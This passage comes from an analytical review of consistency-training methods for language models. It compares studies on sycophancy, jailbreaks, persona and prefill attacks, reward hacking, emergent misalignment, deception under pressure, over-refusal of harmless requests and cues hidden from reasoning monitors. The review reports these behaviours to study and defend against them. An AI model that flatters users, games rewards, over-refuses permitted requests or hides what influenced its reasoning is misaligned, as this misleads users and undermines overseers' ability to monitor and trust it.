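| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

The three Gemma models gained 10 to 12 points without losing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and its accuracy fell by one to three points.

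These figures understate the effect of training because a model sometimes picks the suggested option through its own mistake. If Gemma 3 27B's mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick each one about 6% of the time without a suggestion. With the suggestion, it picked the suggested option 32% of the time before training and 20.5% after BCT. On that assumption, the part caused by the suggestion fell from about 26 percentage points to about 15, a drop of a little less than half.

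Han and colleagues measured this part directly by asking every question with and without the suggestion. Their training and test questions came from MMLU but did not overlap. The table gives averages over three models.

| | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Increase caused by the suggestion | 9.7 points | 5.5 points | 2.4 points |

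OPCT, which scores the model's own attempts, removed about three quarters of the effect, and ordinary fine-tuning on clean answers removed somewhat less than half.

Fine-tuning was also more damaging. In their abstract, Han and colleagues cite a 28-point drop on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. They don't name the model there, but it is probably gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. After BCT against sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability, while OPCT kept it within about seven points of its starting level. An earlier BCT version had collapsed because some of its training answers contained no reasoning. Losses this large are not typical of BCT, since accuracy hardly changed in Irpan and colleagues' experiments.

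The ranking of BCT and ACT also differs between studies. Irpan and colleagues found the two methods about equally good on Gemma 3 4B. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments on the same model, suggesting a wrong answer raised the rate at which the model chose it by 52 percentage points both before training and after BCT, but by only 0.1 points after ACT. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and updated all the attention weights, whereas Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on matrices for one pass through 4,000 prompts. Such differences in training may matter more than the choice between BCT and ACT.

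### Other forms of pressure

Gautam and colleagues also ran a different kind of sycophancy test, from Anthropic, which measures how often a model agrees with the user on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. A model without sycophancy would agree half the time. The five untrained models agreed 90% of the time on average.

ACT cut the effect of suggestions on MMLU answers by 97%, but on the Anthropic test it lowered agreement only to 80%, which removes a quarter of the excess over 50%. MLPCT, which matches activations inside the layers, and AttCT, which matches attention weights, lowered it to 84%. BCT lowered it to 78%, but almost all of the drop came from Gemma 3 27B, where agreement fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models improved by one to five points. Most of what these models learned about ignoring a suggested exam answer evidently did not transfer to ignoring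 a user's opinions.

New wordings of a familiar prompt were easier to handle. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmful advice, for instance about extreme sports, under a system prompt that described the bad behaviour. This technique, *inoculation prompting*, is meant to confine the behaviour to that prompt. The models behaved well without the prompt, but with it, 29% to 40% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

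The researchers then applied BCT with this prompt as the wrapping, using at most 200 of each model's own good answers. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero. For the extreme-sports models, they stayed at or below 3% even when the researchers paraphrased the prompt or only hinted at the behaviour. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice did about as well, except under a general prompt that explicitly told them to be malicious. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead achieved only part of this reduction, so most of it came from pairing the prompts.

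In a *persona attack*, the prompt contains many harmless biographical facts about a person, and the model begins to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 figures. Before BCT, the model took on harmful identities 93% of the time when the prompt contained 32 facts. After BCT, it never did for any of the 43 figures absent from training. But the four test questions were also among the 19 used in training, so the model may simply have learned its usual answers to them. The result therefore shows transfer to new people but not to new questions.

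MLPCT also stopped the model from adopting any persona, but when the facts described harmless people such as Marie Curie, the average safety rating of the model's answers fell from 90 to 60 out of 100. After BCT, that rating was 100.

### Jailbreaks, old and new

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues used two sets of harmful prompts, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer its refusal of the plain request over its answer to the jailbreak version. The last row uses refusals written by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

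| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, average of both | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT stopped nine out of ten attacks that had worked before. It also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests, up from one in sixteen. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, since these requests were chosen to look dangerous. The two harmless sets contain only 191 requests in total, so the margin of error for the share answered is wide, from 67% to 84% for BCT and from 82% to 94% for ACT.

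Some of this over-refusal comes from the experiment's design. Because the training targets were all refusals, a model could do well by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. Developers usually add harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers, but Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation. They also picked the settings with the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, and note that some milder settings reduced helpfulness less. Combining ACT with BCT gave almost the same results as BCT alone, with 6.6% of attacks succeeding and 75.7% of harmless requests answered.

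Fine-tuning on another model's refusals (the last row of the table) also stopped most attacks, and it preserved more helpfulness than BCT. This matters for the argument about invariance because it shows that the resistance doesn't depend on the model supplying its own targets. Training it on refusals of wrapped requests seems to be enough.

It is unclear how much of the gain extends to new jailbreaks, because Irpan and colleagues tested a mix of jailbreaks seen and unseen in training and report only the combined result. Unseen jailbreaks succeeded at most 5.8% of the time if they made up half of the ClearHarm prompts, and at most 29% if they made up a tenth. These limits assume that every success came from an unseen jailbreak.

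Irpan and colleagues found that BCT lowered attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but Gautam and colleagues could not reproduce the gain. They measured 49% before BCT and 51% after, and their average over five models went from 35% to 36%. They had only 164 usable training requests for Gemma 3 27B, from a different jailbreak collection, while Irpan and colleagues had at least 830 examples for each model. BCT can evidently work very well against jailbreaks, but not with every set of training data and settings.

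AttCT did better in the same experiments, lowering attack success from 35% to 27% on average across the five models and halving it on Gemma 3 27B. But it made one model, Qwen3-4B, much less safe. Attack success on that model rose from 6% to 27% on ClearHarm and by 20 points on each of two other jailbreak sets. Qwen3-4B had refused almost everything before training, and so few attacks had worked on it that only 65 training requests were left.

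Gautam and colleagues report that training left general ability intact, with the average score on three tests changing by at most 1.3 points. For the two Gemma models, however, that average is identical to three decimal places before training and after all 16 training runs. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and may mean that the tests were run on the untrained weights.

### New prompt writers and new subjects

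Inputs described as "out-of-distribution" are sometimes fairly similar to the training data. Wang and colleagues tested AIR, which pulls a model's open-ended answers towards the standard of its checkable ones, on safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics. Their out-of-distribution prompts cover the same three fields as the training prompts, but other language models wrote them, following other procedures.

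The 33.49% improvement in their abstract is a gain in *group accuracy*. A group contains several versions of one question and counts as correct only if the model gets every version right. This is a strict measure, since a model that got each of five versions right 85% of the time, independently, would get the whole group right only 44% of the time. The table gives group accuracy on the out-of-distribution prompts for Qwen 2.5 14B, trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

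| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.73% | 14.71% | 40.71% | 23.05% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.82% | 3.68% | 42.48% | 18.33% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.78% | 47.79% | 61.06% | 56.54% |

The gain is thus 33.49 percentage points, and group accuracy more than doubled. Accuracy on single prompts rose from 72.7% to 85.8%.

AIR's advantage in group accuracy was 12.7 points on prompts built like the training ones. It was larger on the new prompts because the model trained without AIR did so badly there. On safety, that model's group accuracy fell from 71% on familiar prompts to 14% on new ones, while the AIR model's fell from 85% to 61%. With GSPO, a related training method, AIR added 24.6 points on the new prompts, although group accuracy in mathematics fell from 54.9% to 51.3%.

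These scores are weak evidence about over-refusal. The safety questions come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so a model that refuses too readily loses little on them. The mathematics results rule out a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses harmless questions about, say, household chemicals.

Han and colleagues tested OPCT on a larger shift, from one subject to another. They trained models to volunteer safety warnings about medicines, chemicals, cybersecurity and the care of older people, then tested them on animals, children and outdoor activities. None of the safety facts in the test had appeared in training, so the models had to recall them on their own. OPCT did better than fine-tuning on two of three models and equally well on the third. Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless questions about related topics fell from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1 because it refused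 too often on a few of them. The other two models showed no such loss.

### An attacker that adapts

BCT and OPCT seemed equally effective against a fixed set of jailbreaks. When Han and colleagues tested both methods on new harmful requests, 32% to 38% of attacks succeeded on models with neither kind of training, compared with at most 4% after either one.

A real attacker would adapt to the defence, so the researchers trained another language model to attack each defended model separately. The attacking model had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table shows the results alongside accuracy on MATH-500, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

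| Model | Test | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Attack success | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| | MATH-500 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| | GPQA | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| | IFEval | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Attack success | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| | MATH-500 | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| | GPQA | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| | IFEval | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Attack success | 94% | 0% | 0% |
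| | MATH-500 | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| | GPQA | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| | IFEval | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

In their abstract, Han and colleagues say the BCT models withstood 87% of the attacks in this test, but in their introduction they say 87% of the attacks succeeded. The introduction is wrong, because the BCT models in the results table withstood 83%, 88% and 100% of the attacks, or 90% on average. Elsewhere, the researchers put attack success on the two Qwen models at about 12% and 4%. They don't explain why these figures differ from the table, but by these figures too, BCT stopped most attacks.

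BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means very little because the model was no longer useful after BCT. It solved 7% of mathematics problems, down from 91%, and Han and colleagues report that it also refused far too much. The two Qwen models allow a fairer comparison, and OPCT was clearly more robust than BCT on both.

OPCT also reduced some capabilities, despite the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost 22 points on MATH-500 and 19 on GPQA, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on IFEval. The comparison may be unfair to BCT, which was trained on 100 harmful requests at ten times OPCT's learning rate, apparently without the ordinary instructions that made up half of Chua and colleagues' training data. Some of the damage from BCT could come from these choices.

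A model with an attack success rate of zero might still be breakable. Zero successes in 83 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The attacker was one small model with 7 billion weights, and it started from examples of the same type of jailbreak that the defended models had trained on.

### Other kinds of failure

The most distant kind of generalisation is from one kind of misbehaviour to another. Gautam and colleagues took three versions of Gemma 3 27B, each trained against one problem, and tested them on four. One of the four was *frustration*, in which Gemma produces text that resembles emotional distress after users repeatedly reject its answers. The frustration score is another language model's rating of this text from 0 to 10, averaged over 20 turns. The last column shows how much compliance with harmful requests rises when an attacker writes the first words of the answer.

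| Trained against | Effect of suggestions, untrained = 1 | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Added compliance under prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 87%, disputed | 0.54 | 40 points |

In the third row, training on jailbreaks more than halved the effect of suggestions and nearly eliminated frustration, though the model had seen neither problem in training. Greater resistance to jailbreaks can't explain these improvements, because the training had no effect on jailbreaks themselves.

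Any further fine-tuning might have some of these effects. As a control in their frustration experiments, Gautam and colleagues trained the same model on 1,868 ordinary instructions. Its frustration score on mathematics puzzles fell from 4.50 to 3.20 without a consistency objective. The table has no such control for the model trained on jailbreaks. In a LessWrong post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues describe the three trained models as cherry-picked from their strongest results, so a typical model would probably transfer less well.

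It is unclear whether the 87% in the last row measures attack success or refusal. In the main text and the post, Gautam and colleagues treat it as attack success, and suggest that a model trained to stay calm and keep engaging also keeps engaging with dangerous requests. But the paper's appendix lists the same figures, 49% before training and 87% after, as refusal rates, which would mean the training made the model refuse dangerous requests far more often. The appendix also gives 34% to 39% for the models trained with ACT, AttCT and MLPCT. Gautam and colleagues conclude that these three methods made refusal worse, which is true only if the figures are refusal rates. So the column in the main table is probably mislabelled, and the best-known example of harmful transfer may not be real.

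Other examples don't depend on that column. Training against sycophancy with MLPCT raised the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91. Training against frustration with BCT made the model 14.4 points more likely to follow a misleading argument for a wrong answer. Staying agreeable is appropriate when a user says only "try again", but not when the user makes a bad argument.

The effect of training on the same model also depended on whether the persona facts came before or after the question, a difference a person would hardly notice. Training raised the model's average safety rating over five harmful figures from 53 to 63 when the facts came first, but lowered it from 78 to 48 when they came after the question.

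### Where matching internal states backfires

The methods that match internal states are poorly suited to frustration. The table compares all four methods after training on frustrated conversations with Gemma 3 27B. Each cell gives the figure for open-ended requests, then the figure for mathematics puzzles. In the last column, the researchers had told the model it could end itself with a command.

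| Training | Highly distressed at turn 20 | Chose to end itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 89% | 42% / 47% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78% / 47% | 18% / 9% |
| BCT | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| ACT | 90% / 87% | 45% / 39% |
| AttCT | 85% / 91% | 37% / 43% |
| MLPCT | 89% / 95% | 32% / 36% |

On open-ended requests, all three internal methods clearly increased the distress. On the puzzles, distress was already so common that there was little room for change. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the internal methods made the model worse overall, but the model chose to end itself slightly less often in five of the six comparisons.

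Their explanation for the failure is convincing. When a prompt adds a suggestion or a role-play, each word it shares with the clean prompt has a counterpart to match. After 20 rejected answers, most of the conversation has no counterpart, because the clean prompt contains only the original question. Many internal states then satisfy the loss equally well, and nothing makes the calm one more likely. BCT avoids the problem because it trains on the calm answer. It lowered MMLU accuracy by about one point, compared with about four for the internal methods, and lowered the rating for multi-turn conversation from 9.5 to 9.1 out of 10.

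Prefill attacks expose a similar weakness. On a separate set of 50 harmful requests, prefilled words raised compliance by 36 points in untrained Gemma 3 27B and by 52 points in untrained Llama 3.1 8B. BCT reduced both increases to zero and lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than a point. ACT's loss gives almost no useful signal, but training on it still did harm. It hardly helped Llama resist the attack and lowered its MMLU score by nine points. On Gemma, it more than doubled the effect of the attack, to 80 points.

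### Larger models

In the experiments of Irpan and colleagues, larger Gemma models without special training do not resist jailbreaks better than smaller ones, which suggests that prompt invariance does not come with scale. Each cell below gives the figures before and after BCT.

| Model | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% | 39.2% → 16.8% | 82.5% → 79.8% |
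| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% | 44.4% → 17.4% | 83.9% → 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% | 51.4% → 20.3% | 93.8% → 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% | 55.5% → 18.4% | 95.1% → 91.2% |

Before training, the larger model was more vulnerable in three of the four comparisons. After BCT, size made little difference except on ClearHarm with Gemma 3, where the larger model did much better. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect scale alone to solve the problem.

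BCT lowered the Gemma models' helpfulness by three to five points (last column), compared with 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini refused a quarter of harmless requests, but large reductions in attack success don't always require that much over-refusal.

Greater general ability doesn't guarantee consistency either. On Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution safety prompts, GPT-5.2 got 85% of single prompts right but only 26% of whole groups. Qwen 2.5 14B, a much weaker model, got 61% of groups right after training with AIR. Qwen had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of task, but GPT-5.2's low group score shows that a strong model can respond correctly to one wording of a prompt and incorrectly to another.

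## When consistency training strengthens bad behaviour

Irpan and colleagues state that BCT and ACT help only if the model already responds correctly to the clean prompt. If the training works perfectly, the rate of bad answers on wrapped prompts becomes the rate on clean ones. A model that answers 40% of wrapped prompts and 5% of clean prompts badly then improves by 35 percentage points on wrapped prompts. If it instead answers 60% of clean prompts badly, it gets worse by 20 points.

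### Models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this condition in a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They fine-tuned seven open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in four ways. Then they applied consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again.

- *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task without doing what it is meant to achieve. The 24 test tasks gave the models chances to hard-code the answers to a program's tests, for example, or to pick a lenient grader.
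- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow bad habit, here risky financial advice. The test used open questions on other subjects, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- For *sycophancy*, the models trained on about 20 problems in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.
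- For *spurious correlation*, the models learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which the word "ambiance" predicted a good rating.

Besides BCT and ACT, the study covered five methods in which the model writes its own training answers to new prompts:

- *Self-confidence* samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- *Diverse decoding* generates three answers by different procedures and lets a small separate model pick the best.
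- *Multi-view consistency* asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step one and a structured one, and keeps the plain answer if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- *Self-refinement* has the model improve its own draft.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model score its answer from 0 to 5, and includes the score in the training text.

Africa and Mani count 602 runs, but their results add up to 682, because ACT and BCT had 80 runs each, not 80 together.

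### Large changes from ACT and BCT

The changes in the table are averages in percentage points, and the figures in brackets show how many of 20 runs reduced the misbehaviour.

| Failure | Average rate before | Change after ACT | Change after BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 (20) | −48.5 (19) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 (19) | −17.5 (19) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 (2) | +10.0 (7) |
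| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 (6) | −13.2 (14) |

The results for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and the rise in sycophancy after ACT, remain statistically significant after correction for the study's 28 comparisons, but the other three results do not.

These large effects may come partly from damage to the models. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the models scored 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. On GPQA, another multiple-choice test, they scored 5% and 1.5%, far below guessing, so many of their answers were probably unusable. A model this damaged can't exploit a grader very well, which could explain the fall in reward hacking. It also can't work out that a user's arithmetic is wrong, which could explain the rise in sycophancy, since the judge of that test had only two options, "agreed" and "corrected".

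The ability scores are doubtful, however. For the five other methods, Africa and Mani average the scores from the same 482 runs both by method and by model. The averages by method are all above 52%, but those by model range from 25% to 42%, so they can't both be right. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, BCT and ACT hardly changed MMLU accuracy.

ACT may also have had little training signal, because it compares only the words that two prompts share at the end. In the published sycophancy example, the clean prompt ends with the numbers 56 and 21, while the wrapped prompt ends with "Is this right?" In the financial example, the added text comes last.

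### A shortcut that reverses at test time

The restaurant test is a direct test of correlation shift in language models. From a public collection of reviews, Africa and Mani trained on only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't, so the mention alone predicts whether a training review is positive. The test set contains 4,279 reviews with the opposite pattern, so predictions based on that mention are always wrong. On Ye and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the correlation shift is 1 if equally many reviews mention ambiance in both sets. It was 0.8 in the earlier example with coloured digits.

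The score is the share of test reviews on which the model follows the old pattern. A model that looked only for the word would score 100%, and one that judged every review correctly would score 0%. The average of 40% before consistency training is hard to interpret. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and if 3 and 4 count as positive and 0 and 1 as negative, a model that picked at random would also score 40%.

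Consistency training had no reliable effect on this score. ACT raised it in 14 of 20 runs and BCT lowered it in 14 of 20, but chance could plausibly explain each result ($p = 0.115$). The five other methods changed it by less than four points on average.

This would be expected if the training pairs didn't vary the spurious feature. A model can give consistent ratings across many versions of a review while relying on "ambiance" in all of them. To remove the shortcut, BCT would need pairs in which only one review mentions ambiance, with a correct rating as the target. Africa and Mani give examples of their pairs only for sycophancy and financial advice, so it is unclear whether the restaurant pairs were like this.

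### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani also prove a result about methods that generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Let $S$ be the score of an answer, and let $M$ be 1 if the answer is bad and 0 otherwise. The chance that an answer with score $s$ is bad is

$$\eta(s)=P(M=1\mid S=s)$$

Suppose we draw $k$ independent answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The chance that this answer is bad is the average of $\eta$ at the top score, and a larger $k$ pushes the top score up. So if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be bad as a random one, and increasing $k$ can only raise that likelihood or leave it unchanged. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

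Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. With three candidates, the chosen answer has a high score unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight. The chance that it is sycophantic is then

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 60\% + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 40\% = 57.5\%$$

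With 16 candidates it is almost exactly 60%. It can never exceed 60%, because selection can't produce answers worse than the worst score group.

The proposition assumes independent draws from one distribution, which clearly holds for only one of the seven methods, self-confidence. It also describes only the answers chosen for training, and a model trained on them may change by more or less than the answers do.

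### Evidence against selection as the main cause

Africa and Mani think selection explains little of what they observed. They first measured $\eta$ and found it nearly flat in most cases. For diverse decoding and reward hacking on the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, the share of bad answers ranged from 47% to 56% across ten score groups. Selection could therefore change the share of bad training answers by at most nine percentage points, but reward hacking in the large models rose by 23 points on average.

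For reward hacking on the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, the top-scoring answers were bad less often than the lowest-scoring ones, according to the paper. The proposition therefore predicts an improvement, and reward hacking did fall, by 15 points on average. Yet the paper treats this case as an exception, in which higher scores should lead to more misbehaviour.

Their second piece of evidence is that training works without any selection. They varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 on the base version of the same Llama. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22% with one candidate, when there is nothing to select from, and by 7% with 16. Self-confidence reduced it by 17% with one, 19.5% with four and 10% with 16. These figures may be relative changes, since a related table lists a fall of 39% from the same starting rate of 22.8%, which is impossible in percentage points.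 If so, the largest reduction is only about five percentage points, and the differences between settings are smaller.

The third, greedy self-training, is a control in which the model trains on one answer per prompt, generated by picking the most likely next token at every step. The table gives average changes in percentage points.

| Training | Reward hacking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy self-training | −7.1 | −0.7 |
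| Self-confidence | −2.8 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | +6.0 |

The control, which trained a model on its own answers, reduced reward hacking more than three of the five consistency methods did. Diverse decoding reduced it far more than the control, so its varied answers or its ranking model must also matter. Africa and Mani conclude that selection and refinement contribute to sycophancy, since four methods raised it and the control did not. But only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in matched runs, and the control also generated its answers differently.

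Africa and Mani attribute most of the effects to a *distributional shift*, meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from the model's usual output. This doesn't fully explain the effects with one candidate, because the training answers are then the model's usual output, apart from somewhat less random sampling and a length limit, so the shift should be small. Africa and Mani acknowledge that a full causal account is still missing.

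Training ordinary models on their own answers can also change their behaviour. Gupta and colleagues trained two such models on BCT's target answers without the misleading suggestions. For the type of suggestion used in training, this reduced how often Gemma 2 2B followed suggestions by two thirds as much as BCT did, but it made Llama 3.1 8B follow suggestions more often.

### Brittle and coherent misbehaviour

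To explain why reward hacking fell and sycophancy rose, Africa and Mani distinguish brittle misbehaviour, which varies with the wording of the prompt or the way an answer is generated, from coherent misbehaviour, which stays the same. Consistency training should weaken brittle misbehaviour and strengthen coherent misbehaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise. The reward hacks were more varied. In some, the model repeated a question to raise a count, and in others it guessed at test cases.

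To measure coherence, they compared the training answers from a small and a large Llama on the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this compares two models, whereas the theory concerns one model under different conditions. The tasks could also account for the difference, since there are fewer ways to discuss a greatest common divisor than to cheat on a programming task.

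Emergent misalignment fits the theory poorly. Africa and Mani define it as coherent misbehaviour but group it with the brittle failures, and it decreased in 72% of all runs, more often than any other failure.

The results for the largest models are also difficult to reconcile with the theory. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently. That would make the results consistent with the theory, but they proposed it after seeing the results and have no separate measure of coherence. The ten runs also come from only two models, each with one random seed.

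If the theory is right, the most worrying cases are ones the study did not include. One is scheming, in which a model deceives its developers to pursue its own goals. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be coherent.

### Why earlier studies found less sycophancy

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, but not in the models Africa and Mani studied, which were already sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before consistency training. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave unbiased answers to clean prompts, so training spread good behaviour, whereas Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts.

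The published example doesn't fit this account, though the account is sensible in general. A clean prompt that only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 contains no answer from the user to agree with. Training the model to copy its response to that prompt should therefore reduce agreement with a wrong answer, unless the model had learned to confirm and praise whatever the user wrote. Damage from training explains the rise in sycophancy at least as well.

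The five other methods give clearer evidence because they seem to have done less damage. Sycophancy rose by an average of about four points across their 124 runs, but almost all of that came from the 25 runs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the average rise was 19.8 points. On the instruction-tuned version, sycophancy fell by 0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against the effect, and warn that some developers apply consistency training to base models first.

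It is also unclear how well deliberately induced misbehaviour represents accidental misbehaviour. Twenty arithmetic problems may produce a shallower habit than months of training on users' approval. Another language model judged the answers for sycophancy and emergent misalignment, though the emergent misalignment result kept the same direction under stricter and looser cut-offs.

A more direct test would use a model that behaves badly on clean prompts and well on wrapped ones, and check whether BCT makes the wrapped behaviour worse. AISI's research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, still lists as an open question whether consistency training can remove misalignment the model starts with.

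### Harm when the clean answer is right

Later studies have mostly examined models whose clean answers are good. In *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues call BCT a "low-cost propagator" because it took the good behaviour the model showed with no system prompt and extended it to the prompt that had triggered harmful advice. This supports the general account, since BCT spread the behaviour it started from.

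In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that knew certain facts but misstated them when a system prompt told them to please the user or play a role. They trained only on questions that the model answered truthfully under a neutral prompt and falsely under pressure. Training on the truthful answers, as BCT does, removed almost all of the deception.

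However, the models also learned to ignore the system prompt. They followed harmless instructions less often, revealed secrets they had been asked to keep, and no longer mentioned the pressure in their reasoning. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. Tests of deception or general ability don't detect it. It resembles the excessive invariance of the digit classifiers that kept their answer after the digit had changed.

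Their remedy keeps the truthful answer as the target but adds a sentence to the reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to yield to it. They also train on the original model's responses to legitimate system prompts. This lowered deception on new questions from 50–67% to 1–2.5%, and the models still followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. However, the change was shallow, since ten steps of training on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception.

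BCT can also hide a cue's influence without removing it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked at questions where a misleading cue still changed the model's answer after training. On both models they tested, BCT made the reasoning much less likely to mention the cue, even for types of cue not used in training. BCT trains the model to copy its answers to prompts without the cue, and those answers never mention one, so the training penalises any mention. Their own method, RMCT, does not score the reasoning and largely preserved mentions of the cue, except for the training cue on gpt-oss-20b. Someone who monitors a BCT-trained model by reading its reasoning could therefore wrongly conclude that a cue had no effect on the answer.
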